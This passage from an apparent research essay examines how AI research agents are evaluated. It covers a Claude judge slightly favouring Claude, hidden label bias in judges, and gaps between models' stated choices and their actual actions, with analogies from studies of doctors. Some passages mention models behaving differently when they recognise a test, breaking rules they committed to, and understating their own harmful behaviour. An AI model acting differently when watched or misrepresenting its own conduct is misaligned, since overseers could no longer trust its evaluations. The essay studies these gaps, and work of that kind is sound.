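Unlike a false warning or an old score, an ending contains real information about which direction was better, but a judge may give it too much weight. An experimenter could measure this by having the same model judge each pair with and without the ending. If the verdicts changed mainly where the researcher's step was a reasonable gamble, hindsight would be the likely cause.

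### Whether a Claude judge favours Claude

In the detour study, a Claude model judged other Claude models against people. The 5.1 system card includes a test of whether Claude favours Claude models when it acts as a judge. Claude graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output, and was told either that Claude had produced them or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the author was Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. Anthropic had first seen the tendency in Opus 4.7.

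A bias that small would rarely change a verdict unless the two steps were nearly equal. But the test varied only the stated author of the same text, so it can't show whether a judge prefers steps that sound like its own reasoning. That preference is the greater risk when one proposal comes from a closely related model.

Bias can also work against the models. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as a language model's, and answers labelled as an expert's to both. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed how often GPT-4o picked the first one by 18 percentage points. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations, so reading those explanations would not reveal the bias. If the judge in the detour study could tell which step came from a researcher, this bias would have lowered the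 models' scores.

The control moments do limit how far the judge could have favoured Claude. Suppose it picked the model's step regardless of quality in a fixed share of cases. It would then have picked the model's step at least that often at the control moments, so the share can't be much above 20%. If it was exactly 20%, Mythos Preview's win rate in the remaining comparisons was

(0.64 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 55%

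and the same calculation gives 39% for Opus 4.5. Simple favouritism could therefore account for a good part of the models' scores, but not for the difference between them. The calculation doesn't cover a judge that favours Claude only when the researcher's step went badly.

An experimenter can reduce these biases by rewriting both steps in the same style, hiding who proposed each one, and using judges from several companies. To find out how often the judge is right, the experimenter would still have to save the state at some of these moments and run both steps several times. An agent, rather than the original researcher, would finish the work in those runs.

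## Whether a model does what it says it would choose

In Anthropic's detour study, models proposed a next step and a judge scored the proposal. Nobody checked whether the models would have taken that step if left to work on the problem. A forced-choice probe doesn't test this either, so finding out requires a separate experiment.

### Asking some copies and leaving others alone

The experimenter starts from one saved state and sets up three groups:

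- Some copies of the agent answer a forced-choice probe.
- Other copies carry on unasked. A reader who doesn't know the branch values sorts what each one does into the listed options, with an extra category for anything else.
- Fresh instances of the same model get only a text rendering of the prefix and answer the same probe.

Comparing the asked copies with the unasked ones shows the effect of asking. Comparing the asked copies with the fresh instances shows how much an answer depends on being inside the run, with the agent's own instructions, tools and earlier reasoning. The benchmark by Pan and colleagues, like other tests built from old runs, uses only a text rendering of the run.

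The unasked copies need to run only until they commit to a direction, which usually takes far less compute than a rollout. A copy should count as committed only when it starts real work, such as a training job, because agents often mention an idea and then drop it. If a copy tries two directions, the first one counts.

Suppose there are two options, and 95% of the asked copies pick A while 60% of the unasked copies do A. The distance between the groups is half the sum of the differences over all the options:

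distance = ½ × (|0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40|) = 0.35

or 35 points. If A is worth 10 points more than B, the answers have a mean regret of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points and the actions have a mean regret of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. The probe would make the agent's regret look eight times smaller than it is.

One question and one run could not reveal this. They would agree with probability

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59

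Even if there were no gap between what a model says it would choose and what it does, with asked and unasked copies both choosing A 60% of the time, a single answer and a single run would agree only 52% of the time. One match or mismatch is therefore no evidence about whether a gap exists.

Small groups also make the distance look too large. If both groups had 20 copies and every copy had a 60% chance of choosing A, the true distance would be zero, but the measured distance would average about 12 points. The experimenter can measure this effect by running a second unasked group and comparing it with the first.

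### Why an answer and an action can differ

Asking an agent what it would choose makes it aware that it has a choice. An agent halfway through a routine of small repairs may never stop to consider alternatives. Giving it a list of options also prompts it to compare them and may give it new ideas. Asking another group of copies to propose next steps without a list would separate these effects.

Habit influences a model more when nobody asks it what it would choose. If the last 40 steps were all about relabelling recordings, a language model may continue the pattern. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filling the context with repetitions of one action in a simple game. A model with 2 billion parameters then chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, even when that action earned little reward. A model with 27 billion parameters did so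 only 14% of the time, so the effect of habit may be weaker in large models.

A model asked what it would choose may also see different text from the agent that makes the choice. Many agents shorten or summarise their context during a long run, so a fresh model that reads the full transcript may see a result that the agent has lost. The text rendering should therefore contain exactly what was in the agent's context at the decision point.

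Finally, a neat list of options looks like a test. A model that recognises it as one may answer more carefully than it would act in ordinary work, or give the answer it expects the tester to want.

### Forcing a choice in the middle of the reasoning

The experiment closest to this design tested a model in a maze rather than on research. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. On each turn the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four moves. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, made the model choose a move at each one, and compared that move with the one it had made after reasoning to the end.

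During the first tenth of the reasoning, the forced choice gave the eventual move an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. The average rose to 0.92 in the final quarter. At the last point tested, the forced choice matched the actual move in all 1,276 decisions. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, after an average of six changes.

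A probe that demands an instant answer could therefore show a large gap between what a model says it would choose and what it does, even if that gap mostly disappears when the model can reason first. The perfect match at the end is less impressive because the model had by then written nearly all of its reasoning. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of asking, since the model knew on every turn that it had to pick a move.

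When the researchers moved reasoning from one decision into another, the agent's forced choice followed the inserted reasoning. This suggests that leaving the agent's reasoning out of a text rendering can change the agent's answer.

### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong action

A probe can also show knowledge that the agent has but does not use. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

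Schmied and colleagues measured this kind of failure in a game with several buttons, each with an unknown average reward. A standard algorithm for such games adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far and presses the button with the highest total. The bonus is larger for buttons it has tried less often. The researchers had Gemma2 27B write out this algorithm, calculate the totals and act on them in 64 games of 50 steps each.

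The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but even then it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The correct answer was in its own text just before it acted, so neither a change of context nor a missing question can explain the failure.

When the researchers made sure the model tried every button at the start, its results came close to the algorithm's, so its main weakness was in trying new options. A research agent with the same weakness could explain why an untested direction deserves an experiment and then keep refining the current one. But Gemma2 is much weaker than current models, and departing from the algorithm is not always a mistake in a short game. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma2 models lost less reward over 50 steps than the algorithm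 did.

Newer models show a similar pattern on a longer task. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), an agent manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems such as port congestion raise its costs. With each weekly order, the agent must write down what it thinks is happening. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each played 50 scenarios. They named 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week.

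The four models' skill scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. A score of 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign, and a score of 1 matches a statistical program that gets the same weekly information as the agent. Two models scored below zero, although they named problems slightly faster than the other two.

Diagnosing a problem correctly did not guarantee a good decision, but the models may not have known what the right decision was. An agent can recognise congestion without knowing how much to order. The agents had only a description of each problem in words, while the reference program had the exact probabilities behind it. To find out whether the agents lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, an experimenter could copy the agent each week and ask the copies which of several orders would be cheapest.

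An agent's decisions sometimes reflect knowledge that its stated answers leave out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. They also asked for a decision about the same patient in a separate context, so that neither answer could influence the other. The decisions helped predict whether the patient had the condition, beyond what the stated probability already predicted, so the stated probability didn't include everything the model knew about the patient's condition. For the strongest models, the decisions added only a little.

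### Preferences that predict answers better than work

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorsed with their choices in concrete scenarios.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a scenario about a runaway trolley is still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then work on the one they picked. This gives the choice a consequence, but a model normally does the task it has just picked, so the design cannot show what the model would have done if it had not been asked to choose.

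The researchers did collect some unprompted behaviour by letting the models write about anything they liked. They then wrote questions that would lead to similar texts and mixed them with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on free writing to all the other types. The models' choices therefore seem to agree with their free behaviour here, although the study also found that models prefer well-written questions, which could explain part of the result.

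Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences predicted their advice well but their task performance poorly. They measured how five models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. When asked separately where to donate, the models gave advice that correlated with their rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers then told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for one of the recipients. Two models did slightly better when they preferred the recipient, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Preferences had no significant effect on performance in complex tasks that required tools.

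Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found the same gap between stated preferences and behavior in seven models. The models' choices between outcomes were consistent enough to predict 94.4% of further choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models for essays, translations and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of blind comparisons with texts written for one it ranked low, which is no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort.

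Both studies test whether a preference makes a model work harder, not whether the model takes the direction it picked, so they are only indirect evidence about research choices. They still give a reason to expect that a model's answers to a probe will predict its answers to similar questions better than they predict what it does over hours of unprompted work.

How the question is asked also affects the size of the gap. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models' stated preferences matched their forced choices in scenarios much better when the models could decline to state a weak preference. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many nearly always did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. In a research probe, an agent with no preference might always pick the first option when asked, but split evenly between the two directions when working on its own. Position bias alone would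 then produce a measured gap of 50 points, and asking in both orders would remove that gap.

Some reported gaps between what models say and what they do may also arise because the questions were too broad. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that earlier studies used broad personality traits to predict specific behaviour, often in a different session with a poorly matched context. Broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly in people too, and a stated intention to do one particular thing predicts it much better. Probing at a saved state has an advantage here because the agent is asked about one decision in exactly the context where it has to make it.

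### Models predicting their own behaviour

Asking a model how it usually behaves takes even less effort. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. A good prediction would identify the subjects in which this happened most.

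| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

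Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. When the models had seen the exact questions, their predictions fitted their own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

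These results don't show that a probe at a saved state would do as badly, because predicting a rate across many situations is harder than choosing the next step in one. In the evaluations with long interactions, the models saw only the opening, and Blandfort and Pawar note that such interactions may be hard to forecast. They also could not tell whether recognising a test changed how the models behaved.

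However, the comparison with other predictors is worth copying. An experimenter can ask an unrelated model to predict what the agent will do next. If its predictions are as accurate as the agent's own, the agent's answers contain no special self-knowledge.

If a model gives the same answer in every run, that answer can't predict in which runs the model will act against it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every agent strongly committed to following its rules in every run, yet 2.9–6.2% of runs, depending on the model, ended with a violation under pressure.

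### Doctors on paper and in the clinic

Medical researchers have compared people's answers and actions in much the same way. Peabody and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, sent trained actors on unannounced visits to 20 doctors who had agreed to take part at two US veterans' medical centres. The doctors also answered written cases that matched the actors' cases exactly. With eight cases per doctor, each method produced 160 scores.

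The doctors met 76.2% of the criteria for good care with the actors and 71.0% in written cases. The medical records of the actors' visits showed only 65.6%. The written answers slightly understated what the doctors did but were more accurate than the records. A later study at four sites, which UCSF (2004) describes, found almost the same pattern, with 73% for actors, 68% for written cases and 63% for records.

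Similar averages don't prove that individual doctors do what they write. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the 2000 study and others, and concluded that comparing average scores is the wrong way to validate a substitute for observing behaviour. If half the doctors scored 20 points higher on paper than in practice and the other half 20 points lower, the averages would be identical.

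A Chinese pilot study, *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, compared individual doctors. On a measure that equals 1 when each doctor's two scores are the same, agreement between a computer-simulated patient and an unannounced actor was 0.37 for questions about medical history, 0.27 for physical examination and −0.03 for tests. The researchers could match only 146 scores from 720 visits, but doctors' answers in the simulation were still a poor guide to what a particular doctor would do.

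*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* covers two studies in which health workers saw an actor playing a patient with typical symptoms and, some weeks later, worked through the same case as a hypothetical. They ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test more often in the hypothetical case, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. The workers knew what to do but often didn't do it, which researchers call the know-do gap.

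Asking people to answer as they would really act may not make their answers match their actions. In the Chinese study, *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, the interviewers told the health workers to proceed as they would with a real patient. A similar instruction in a forced-choice probe may work no better on an agent.

### No direct test in long research runs

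None of these experiments used long research runs. *STOCKTAKE* follows its agents through 26 simulated weeks, but they run a business rather than do research. Pan and colleagues asked models to choose at points in old research and engineering runs but didn't let those models continue the runs. Their advice experiment tested whether an agent does better with another model's answers, not whether the other model would have acted on them itself.

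The published figures allow a rough comparison. The engineering questions come from runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents, and 266 of the 390 are detours, in which the agent first took the direction marked wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 55.6% of the engineering questions correctly in both orders, or about 217. Only 124 of the questions were not detours, so at least 217 − 124 = 93 of its correct answers were on detours. In each of those cases, GPT-5.5 chose the correct direction when asked, but an agent running on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 had first taken the other one.

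This doesn't establish a gap, because the questions include only runs in which the agent took a detour. An agent that takes the right direction 90% of the time will still take some detours. Restoring the state before each detour and running 20 copies from there would show whether the detour was typical.

### What a probe is still good for

A difference between what an agent says it would choose and what it does can help diagnose what is wrong with it. The table assumes the experimenter has asked and observed enough copies to know what the agent usually does.

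| When asked | When left alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better option | Does the worse one | The agent has the knowledge but doesn't use it |
| Picks the worse option | Does the worse one | The agent lacks the knowledge |
| Picks the worse option | Does the better one | The probe is misleading, or habit or later reasoning leads the agent the right way |

If an agent doesn't know enough about a technique, it makes sense to train it further or give it more information. If it already has the knowledge, a developer could instead make it list and compare its options before every major decision. That might not be enough, since Gemma2 often failed to use a correct calculation it had just written.

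Probes can still rank models by how well they recognise a good direction, because every model gets the same prefix and the same options. This ranking is useful for choosing a model to advise a researcher or another agent, but it may not be the right one for choosing an agent to work alone. If one model picks the better option in 80% of probes but takes it 50% of the time when working alone, and another picks it in 70% and takes it 65% of the time, the second is the better agent even though the first is the better adviser.

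A developer who needs to know what an agent will do unattended has to let copies of it carry on and count what they do, rather than rely on a probe. Measuring the gap between probe answers and behavior once and subtracting it from later results would not be enough, because a correction from one model or kind of task could make the estimate for another worse. In studies of doctors, the gap varied widely. Their written answers understated their care by about 5 points in one study and overstated their use of tests by 62 points in another.
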